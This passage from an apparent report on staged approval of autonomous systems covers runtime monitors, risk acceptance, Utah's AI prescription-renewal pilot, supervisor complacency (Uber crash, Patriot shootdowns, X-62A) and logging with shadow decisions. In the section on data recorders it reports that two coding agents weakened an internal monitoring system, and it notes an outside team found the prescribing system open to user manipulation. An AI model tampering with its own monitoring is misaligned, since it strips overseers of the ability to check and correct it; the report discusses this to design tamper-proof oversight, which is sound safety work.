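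The monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the same monitor takes over needlessly on 1 flight in 50, and 1 in 100 of those takeovers causes a mishap, perhaps because the aircraft crosses another's path on its way to the safe point. Needless takeovers would then cause a mishap on 1 flight in 5,000, twice the rate of missed violations. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more violations. They also need a fail-safe condition that is actually safe. An aircraft circling a safe point, for example, will eventually run out of fuel.

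Sometimes the limits themselves are wrong. The department acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The XQ-58A's limits, for example, restricted single commands but still allowed unsafe combinations. The department also suggests that machine learning could help detect anomalies. A learned detector may catch problems that fixed rules miss, but it raises the same doubts as the system it checks, so it should supplement the simple monitor, not replace it.

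Every intervention should be recorded as an event for evaluators to examine. Otherwise, a fleet that the monitor has rescued 50 times would have the same mishap record as one that never needed rescuing.

### Who accepts the risk

A named person should accept the risk that remains. MIL-STD-882E requires the appropriate authority to accept it before anyone exposes people or equipment to the hazard. In US military procurement, a service's top acquisition official normally accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest.

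The amount of evidence can therefore affect who has to decide. On their own, 300 clean flights support a mishap probability of 1 in 100, and the standard's matrix rates a catastrophic mishap at that probability as a high risk. With 3,000 clean flights, the rating could fall to serious and the decision could move down one level of authority. This gives programmes a reason to underestimate the risk, so the person who signs should have someone outside the programme check the estimate.

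Some weapons need a further review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and still listed it as policy in its September 2025 guidebook. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve a covered weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must confirm, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and that testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there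 is an urgent military need.

The policy exempts from senior review semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, certain supervised defensive weapons, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The fighter could therefore probably go through every step proposed so far, including electronic attack with a human only watching, without a senior review, and would first need one when it began choosing targets for lethal force. A weapon that has passed the review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets differ substantially from those approved. This fits staged fielding, although officials still have to decide what counts as substantial.

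### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has approved a civilian AI system in stages. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. State law ordinarily leaves that decision to licensed professionals, but Utah's AI office can temporarily waive such rules for a trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

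The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a national database of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It refers unclear cases to a doctor. This is a simpler fail-safe than an aircraft has, although waiting could also harm a patient who runs out of medicine.

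According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries and excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes common medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It originally also included flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, and blood thinners such as apixaban.

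The agreement sets out how doctors' review is to relax.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

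The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, but some press accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a considerably stricter test.

If all 250 patients received renewals without a dangerous recommendation, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such recommendations at about 1 in 83 patients, or 1.2 percent. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none in the first phase. The 250 patients are also spread over 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, and probably none of them takes a rare one such as flecainide. The first phase can reveal common faults, but the safety of the riskier drugs depends mostly on the experts who chose the list and on the rules for sending cases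 to a doctor.

The agreement covers most of what an approval should specify, including monthly reports and the state's right to end the trial at any time. It lists the measures for each phase but sets no passing thresholds, such as a minimum rate of agreement with doctors. It also doesn't tie the approval to a software version, although Doctronic's proposal includes using clinical outcomes to train the system further. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related concern from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, about "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

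In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase. These were good reasons not to stop the first phase, but they did not settle what evidence would justify the second.

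The board's criticism had some effect. In the May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. These proposals weaken the office's argument, made in the same memorandum, that the list already excluded the drugs for which fuller medical records would matter most. The office decided against requiring access to those records, partly because a requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor and partly because it expected the value of the pilot's data to outweigh the remaining risk. The second reason deserves caution because current patients bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to later ones. The State of Utah's undated slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list the removal of one drug, clearer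 liability terms and outside validation of the data.

Liability needed clarifying because Doctronic's terms of service had said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies and requires Doctronic to indemnify the state agencies. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

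About three months after the launch, the AI office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published risk scale, rated the disagreements between its system and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users try to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

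Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the five-month results. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, which raised the share of recommendations supported by at least one doctor to 97 percent. This second review could not lower the figure, because it covered only cases the first doctor had not approved. The system referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious.

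These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state had started an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would make the service more useful, but it would also change the system the doctors had been evaluating.

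In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal the system recommended, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that Utah nevertheless approved that month. One covers renewals by another company, August AI. Doctors again check each renewal before it is issued, and review renewals afterwards only in later phases. Another pilot allows Nolla Health's system to write first-time prescriptions for certain acne medicines, a task that Utah had forbidden to Doctronic.

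## Supervising the approved task

Utah's doctors can take their time over a renewal, because the pharmacy receives nothing until they answer. But supervising a machine as it acts on its own is a safeguard only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before harm occurs.

### The time budget

An authority can check whether those four human steps fit into the time between the first sign of trouble that the supervisor could perceive and the harm itself. That time must also cover the machine's response, such as the time a car takes to stop.

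On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

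| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors first detect the woman, about 350 feet away |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have her in view, 243 feet ahead |
| About 2 seconds | Last moment to begin full braking, by the NTSB's reckoning |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
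| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The car needed about 2 seconds to stop. An attentive operator coming out of the curve therefore had about 1.9 seconds to notice the woman, realize that the car would not yield, decide to brake and press the pedal. The NTSB's method was cautious because a car covers less ground while braking than at full speed, so the real margin was perhaps a second longer. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

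The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only almost instant braking could have stopped the car. An operator who relied on it for a warning would have had too little time to react. A supervisor therefore needs to spot danger without the software's help, or the machine needs to report uncertainty much earlier.

An authority can give the operator more time to react by changing the operating domain. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover 243 feet and about 1.2 seconds to stop, which leaves the operator 5.4 seconds. An aircraft's controller can gain time from distance instead. Suppose the hypothetical fighter heads for forbidden airspace, its controller needs 20 seconds to react, and the aircraft needs another 10 to receive the order and turn. At 200 metres per second, it covers 6 kilometres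 in those 30 seconds, so the alarm has to sound at least 6 kilometres from the boundary.

If one person supervises several machines, the time allowed for a response must also include the wait until that person is free. A controller who spends 10 percent of the time on each of four aircraft has about a 30 percent chance of being busy with another when one of them goes wrong.

### Why supervision weakens as the system improves

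Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 90 percent of these errors. The supervisor then misses one error per 10,000 decisions. If developers made the system's errors ten times rarer and the supervisor still caught 90 percent, only one error per 100,000 decisions would be missed. But a supervisor who encounters only one error in 10,000 decisions has less reason to stay alert. If the catch rate falls to 50 percent, the supervisor misses one error per 20,000 decisions, which is only half the original rate.

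A smaller improvement can let more errors through. If errors become only three times rarer and the catch rate has dropped to 50 percent, an error gets through in 1 in 6,000 cases, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the start.

In road tests, a driver whose self-driving car makes a mistake every few minutes expects the next one and stays ready for it. As mistakes become rarer, the driver's attention drifts, although the car may still fail often enough to be dangerous. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the "valley of degraded supervision" (Koopman, 2019). The problem fades only when the car on its own is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver. Koopman drew his curves from hypothetical data, so testers cannot use them to locate the valley for a particular car.

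Koopman argued that a programme should train and check its supervisors more rigorously as its system goes from immature to moderately mature, even though it will be tempted to relax supervision. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore asked developers to base their safety case on the kinds of failure they expect and how well people can handle them, and not just on evidence that failures are few.

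Like a runtime monitor, a supervisor helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the machine. For example, a person and a camera can both fail to see a dark figure at night. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example where a human notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI system notices 60 percent. If their misses are independent, both overlook only 8 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.4). But if the AI also misses everything the human misses, both overlook 20 percent, and the AI has added nothing. Testers should therefore measure how often supervisors catch the errors this machine makes, rather than infer it from the supervisors' general competence.

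### Evidence on vigilance

The catch rates in the calculation are invented, but research supports the direction of the change. The NTSB's review of earlier work describes automation complacency, or inadequate human monitoring, in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely fails. Complacency is also lower when the task is simple.

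A more recent experiment suggests that alertness can fade very quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a "silent" defect, one that came with no warning. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. Participants often reported high confidence after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this.

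The numbers are small, and the researchers called the evidence for this effect suggestive. Checking an agent's work is also a different job from watching a road. Still, the participants had just been reminded that the agent could fail, and a supervisor in the field may go months without such a reminder. People who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more. Bodily signals varied so much between participants that they were of limited use as a general sign of good oversight, which counts against relying on them as an easy technical remedy.

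### The Patriot crews

The American air defence system Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more clutter and a much greater risk of misidentification. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

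This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a human to direct each engagement. The Army concluded that it could trust the mode and afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience. It therefore loosened supervision based on results with one kind of target and left the remaining supervisors less capable. Hawley warned about the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper.

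In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Patriot still shot down the F-18 under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

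The standby rule added a human decision, but it also gave a routine order a new, lethal effect that the officer either did not know about or had forgotten. A supervisor needs to know at every moment what the machine will do if nobody intervenes and what each command will trigger.

After the second incident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but it also did not launch again. It was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. They often leave too little time to ask permission, so the stricter supervision would have made Patriot useless against them.

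The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considered people very poor at sustained monitoring, and he wrote that a system supervised by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army had ignored his warnings, and his personal account probably gives the human side more weight than an engineer would. Still, it is hard to blame the officer alone, as the Army's board of inquiry came close to doing when it recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight. The crews had followed drills and trusted the system, as they were trained to do.

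### The Uber operator

The operator in Tempe had enough time to intervene but used none of it. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the journey looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted the company for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency.

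Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing away from marked crossings. The company trained operators for this, but its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crossing. Uber therefore relied on its operators to compensate for a foreseeable weakness in the software.

Uber then removed much of what supported those humans. About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events and could have spotted hazards or noticed that the driver was watching television. The remaining operator now had to do the recording as well, which meant looking away from the road. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. Uber's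 software delayed hard braking for one second to reduce false alarms and give the operator a chance to take over. If braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. In staged fielding, a change from two supervisors to one should require its own evidence and approval, even if the car and its software stay the same.

Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. That should have prompted regular checks, but managers mostly continued to review video only after someone reported a possible violation.

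Uber put two people back in each car after the crash. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and turned the cars' factory-installed automatic braking back on. It also changed the software, and in Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the woman. If the simulation is right, the software change did more for safety than making the operator more attentive could have.

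### Safety pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents flew against a human pilot, was much better supervised. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor its systems and switch between agents, and they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

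The pilots had reason to pay attention, because the aircraft behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme. The team increased the danger gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. No pilot could count on noticing and correcting a mistake in that time, so safety also depended on the automatic limits built into the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits these limits with letting the team change the agents and fly them again within hours.

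The X-62A tests suggest that alert experts, short demanding flights and automatic limits work well together in early testing. They provide little evidence about human vigilance, because the pilots had nothing to stop. Even if nobody took over on any of the 21 flights, pilots could still need to take over on up to 13 percent of flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Few programmes can afford two test pilots for every machine once it enters ordinary service.

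### Measuring the supervisor

Porter and colleagues recommended requiring any programme whose safety depends on human control to demonstrate that control. They were especially sceptical of human oversight added late to make up for a fault in the machine.

The most direct test is to plant faults and count how many the supervisor catches. Testers might show the fighter's controller a false position, or insert a civilian radio mast among the proposed targets while the transmitter stays locked. By the rule of three, a supervisor who catches all of 30 planted faults has shown a catch rate of at least about 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To show 99 percent, the supervisor would have to catch all of 300. Testers should also record how long each response took, because a correct response that arrives after the deadline is a miss.

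Planted faults can keep people alert, as the experiment with silent defects suggests. If testers plant one every ten minutes, they'll measure how well people supervise a machine that fails every ten minutes. They should space faults as widely as the trial allows and try to make them unpredictable. A programme may choose to keep planting faults in service, which could keep supervisors sharper, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

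Complacency also takes time to develop, so a two-day trial with new operators would mostly show how they behave while they are still curious about the system. Porter and colleagues advised giving a unit a long period with the system before the formal test, and making the test itself long.

Tests should measure the supervisor's workload during both the busiest and the quietest periods the approval allows. An overloaded supervisor skips some of the monitoring or checks each machine too seldom, and one with almost nothing to do gets bored. The Department of Defense says testers should also vary stress and fatigue.

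A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. An authority that set staffing by accuracy alone would have given both systems the same number of reviewers, although one needed about a third more.

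In ordinary operation, evaluators can look for missed interventions. These are cases in which the machine made a dangerous error and the supervisor did nothing, even if luck or the runtime monitor prevented harm. If independent reviewers find 20 errors in the logs that required intervention, and the supervisor stopped 12 of them, the catch rate on those errors is 60 percent. The true rate may be lower, because the calculation omits errors that both the supervisor and the reviewers missed.

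When a human must approve each action, missing an intervention means approving an action that should have been refused. Larwood and colleagues suggested monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If an officer approves every proposal within two seconds, the machine may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading. Planting a few bad proposals would show whether the officer is still reading them.

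Testers should also measure how much supervisors trust the machine, because trust affects how often they check it. In the X-62A programme, the Air Force's Test Pilot School helped measure how much pilots trusted an AI agent to dogfight while they attended to the wider battle. Porter and colleagues advised measuring trust separately for each task and set of conditions, since a pilot may rightly trust an agent in clear air and distrust it near the ground.

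### Loosening supervision

When an operator intervenes, no one sees what the machine would have done next, so a count of interventions includes both necessary and unnecessary ones. A low count may mean that the machine performed well or that the operator wasn't paying attention.

A clean record under supervision also reflects the performance of the human and machine together. By the rule of three, 3,000 supervised flights without a mishap support a mishap probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight. If the supervisor caught 90 percent of the errors that would have caused a mishap, the same record supports only a limit of 1 in 100 for the aircraft flying alone.

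Before an authority moves a task from approval of each action to watching, it can work out how good the watching has to be. Suppose humans have reviewed 1,000 of the fighter's proposed electronic attacks and correctly refused 5 as dangerous, with no sign that they wrongly approved any. The machine's error rate is then about 1 in 200. If the authority will tolerate 1 in 1,000, a watching supervisor has to catch 80 percent of errors:

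required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable error rate ÷ machine's error rate) = 1 − (1/1,000 ÷ 1/200) = 0.8

Five refusals are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. It could plausibly be about 1 in 100, in which case the supervisor would have to catch 90 percent of errors. The officers' record of refusing bad proposals cannot prove that they would, because the aircraft waited while they decided. When supervising, they have to notice an error unprompted and stop the attack in time. The authority should therefore ask for a new trial with planted faults and realistic workloads, in which supervisors reach the required rate within the time budget. It should also check that the order to stop works when the data link is slow, and that stopping late still prevents most of the harm. If the supervisors fall short, the aircraft should keep waiting for approval.

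Once the supervisor is removed, no one is there to catch the machine's errors, so it has to meet the tolerable error rate unaided. Evaluators should count every intervention that might have been necessary as a failure of the machine, unless they can reconstruct what it would have done. They also need to find out what else the supervisor was contributing. A safety driver may wave a pedestrian across or notice smoke from a tyre, and neither would appear in a list of interventions. The runtime monitor and the fail-safe condition must work without human help. For supervised operation, the Department of Defense recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds well. For unsupervised operation, it recommends testing whether the system makes accurate decisions and follows the human's orders, often in more realistic and changing conditions.

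Koopman's valley lies between these two levels, and Hawley described a similar "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. An authority can shorten its time there by requiring an officer to approve each action until the machine almost meets the standard alone. This takes more labour and rules out tasks that are too fast for approval. An officer who has seen 5,000 good proposals in a row may also become complacent and approve the next one without checking it, but the machine at least does not act while the officer is deciding.

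Removing the supervisor may also be hard to undo. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors' detection rates without AI fell after their clinics introduced AI assistance. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the result fits the older worry that people lose skills they no longer practise. An authority that wants to be able to restore human control has to keep some people regularly practising the task and test their skills.

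## Recording field data and judging decisions the system did not carry out

A supervisor can see what a machine does, but not why, or what it would have done in a task that nobody has approved yet. Evaluators need the machine's own records to learn this.

Porter and colleagues decided against having testers take notes, because there would be too many to take and they would be too coarse. A tester might write "truck on a road, clear day" for two encounters in which the machine's inputs differed in thousands of values and it responded differently. The notes would then make a machine that always gives the same answer to the same inputs seem to behave at random. A human observer also cannot see the steps between input and answer.

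### What each entry must hold

A log entry must record at least the inputs the system received and what it did. An earlier IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), explained why this is not enough. It separated a machine's decision into perception (working out what is there), reasoning (working out what it means) and selection (choosing what to do). An error at any of these stages can produce the same bad behaviour.

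Their example was the Uber crash in Tempe, which had happened three months earlier and which investigators were still examining. The car might have made an error of perception, by mistaking the woman for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or by misjudging where she was on the road. It might have made an error of reasoning, by predicting that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the driver because so many of its alarms were false. In each case, a bystander would have seen a car that did not brake. The investigators later found faults at more than one stage, and correcting the software's poor prediction of her path would not have removed its one-second delay in braking.

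A machine can also decide badly because its information, though accurate, is incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues gave the example of a car that brakes using only feedback from its wheels, when information about temperature or recent weather might help it on ice. The car's own log would show no error, so evaluators need a description of the conditions from another source, such as a weather station.

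The table shows what an entry could hold for the hypothetical fighter.

| Part of the entry | Example | Use to evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Radar signals, images and messages, all timed by one clock | Replaying the situation |
| Internal judgements | "Air-defence radar, 80 percent confident"; no civilian aircraft nearby | Finding the stage at which an error arose |
| Decision | Jam for 40 seconds, or leave alone | Comparing it with the correct decision |
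| Software version | Release number and settings of each component | Keeping the records of different versions apart |
| Conditions | Weather, terrain and traffic | Limiting a claim to the conditions that produced the evidence |
| Supervisor's action | Recalled the aircraft, with the time and reason | Separating the machine's performance from the human's |

The system's internal judgements are the hardest data to obtain. If engineers build the software from modules that pass readable results to one another, the recorder can copy those results. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces no readable intermediate results, and nobody can say in advance which of its internal values matter. The Department of Defense hopes that cognitive instrumentation, the recording of these internal judgements, will let testers distinguish coding errors from weak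 algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. It also warns that the records may not be enough to make an AI component understandable. An authority that wants to know why a machine failed should therefore consider its design long before the first flight.

### From the sensor to the evaluator

Recorded data are of little use unless they reach someone who can read them. Suppose the fighter's sensors produce one gigabyte a second. A two-hour flight would produce 7.2 terabytes, which would take about 67 days to send over a link of 10 megabits a second. The aircraft therefore has to store most of its data until it lands. But if it crashes, evaluators may lose the record they most need, so it should send at least its decisions and the main reasons for them during the flight.

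Storage is limited too, and Sparrow and colleagues noted that military machines have little space, weight or power to spare for instruments. Porter and colleagues suggested recording almost everything early in testing, when nobody knows which variables matter, and only a core set after fielding. Engineers should still be able to record more when an update arrives or after a mishap.

The rule for which data to save can distort the evidence. If the fighter saves full data only when its attack software detects a target, it will save none for the targets the software missed. It should also save full data from a random sample of ordinary flight and from any period when a separate sensor, a supervisor or the runtime monitor flagged something unusual.

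The whole chain has to be secure. Porter and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who can read the data could partly reverse-engineer the machine. One who can alter the data could corrupt both the system's later training and the evaluation. Engineers can also use the same connections to feed artificial situations into the machine for training exercises, but this gives an attacker another way in.

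The system must also be unable to tamper with the recorder, because a capable system may weaken its own monitoring during ordinary work. Two of OpenAI's coding agents did so in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An aircraft could carry a separate recorder that lets the autonomy software add entries but not delete them. If the recorder numbers every entry, evaluators can also see when one is missing, and they should investigate a gap as they would a monitor intervention.

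People outside the vendor may be unable to use the data even if they have a legal right to it. The Department of Defense warns that vendors may invent their own labels and formats if the contract sets no standard, and may not explain them clearly to independent testers. The contract should therefore specify the format and require the vendor to supply the tools for decoding the data.

Porter and colleagues wanted the formal requirements for virtually every autonomous system to include all of this, from the recording equipment to the storage. They warned that programmes risk chaos if they leave the data pipeline until the system is mature. The pipeline is expensive, and the Department of Defense notes that it takes engineering work, adds complexity and produces a large volume of data. But staged fielding gives an unusually strong reason to build it early, because if the first hundred reconnaissance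 flights take place without a recorder, nobody can later find out what the aircraft would have attacked.

### Making a shadow decision

Tesla was already using a version of the idea before the IDA team wrote its report. Porter and colleagues described the company's "shadow testing" as partly similar to their proposal. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites an April 2019 Forbes article about it and research on "silent testing". Software can calculate what it would do while a person drives the car, without controlling anything. The fighter goes further because it carries out one task itself while making shadow decisions about another.

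On a reconnaissance flight, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The aircraft picks up a signal that might come from an enemy radar. The attack software receives the same live data as it would on an attack mission.
2. The software makes a complete decision, including what to jam, when and for how long. It also records each decision to leave something alone, because without these evaluators could not count missed targets or calculate an error rate.
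3. The lock on the transmitter blocks the command. The recorder stores the decision before anyone knows how the encounter will turn out.
4. The aircraft continues its reconnaissance and keeps recording, so that later images or signals can reveal what the source really was.
5. Evaluators work out the correct decision by a rule they set beforehand, without looking at the software's answer.
6. They compare the two and count each type of error separately, for each set of conditions.

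After the third step, the software has to continue from the real situation, in which the radar is still transmitting. The record can therefore show how the fighter would have started an engagement, but not what it would have done next if its jamming had failed.

Comparing the software's decision with what a human did is easy, because the human's action is already in the log, but it should not replace the fifth step. Two good drivers may respond differently to the same situation, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that tests on recorded data often penalise valid alternatives. Agreement can also mislead, since the human may have made the same mistake as the software. Evaluators can use disagreements to choose which cases to examine, but should not count every disagreement as an error.

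### Observed and reconstructed outcomes

To judge a decision the system did not carry out, evaluators need to know what would have happened if it had. If the decision would not have changed events, they can look at what happened next. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct how events would have unfolded.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, illustrate the difference with an invented log from a driverless car's safety monitor. Several times during a drive, the monitor receives the car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. Its decisions take effect here. The distances are to another object on the road, and the closing speed is how fast the car is approaching it.

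| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's decision | Correct decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | Reconstructed | False alarm |
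| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Observed | Missed danger |

In entry 422, the monitor allowed the plan and the car then broke a safety condition, so the outcome shows that the monitor was wrong. In entry 420, the monitor intervened and nothing bad happened, but this does not show whether the intervention was necessary. Evaluators had to use the earlier data to work out what the car would have done if the monitor had allowed the plan, and they concluded that it would have been safe.

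The three measurements in each row are not enough to judge these cases. At its current closing speed, the car would have reached the object in about 3.08 seconds in entry 419, where intervening was correct, and in only 3.04 seconds in entry 421, where intervening would have been wrong. The evaluators' answers depend on other details, such as the planned path, so a log that kept only speed and distance could not be used to check them.

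Entry 418 shows why the log needs to include the conditions. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the claim covers one software version at junctions with traffic lights, in a city, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The car in entry 418 was going slightly faster than that, so the entry does not count towards the claim, even though the monitor was right.

A monitor that runs only in shadow mode is easier to judge because the car never acts on its decisions. If the monitor would have braked but nobody did, evaluators can see whether the car got into danger. They need to reconstruct what would have happened only if something else changed the outcome, such as the safety driver braking.

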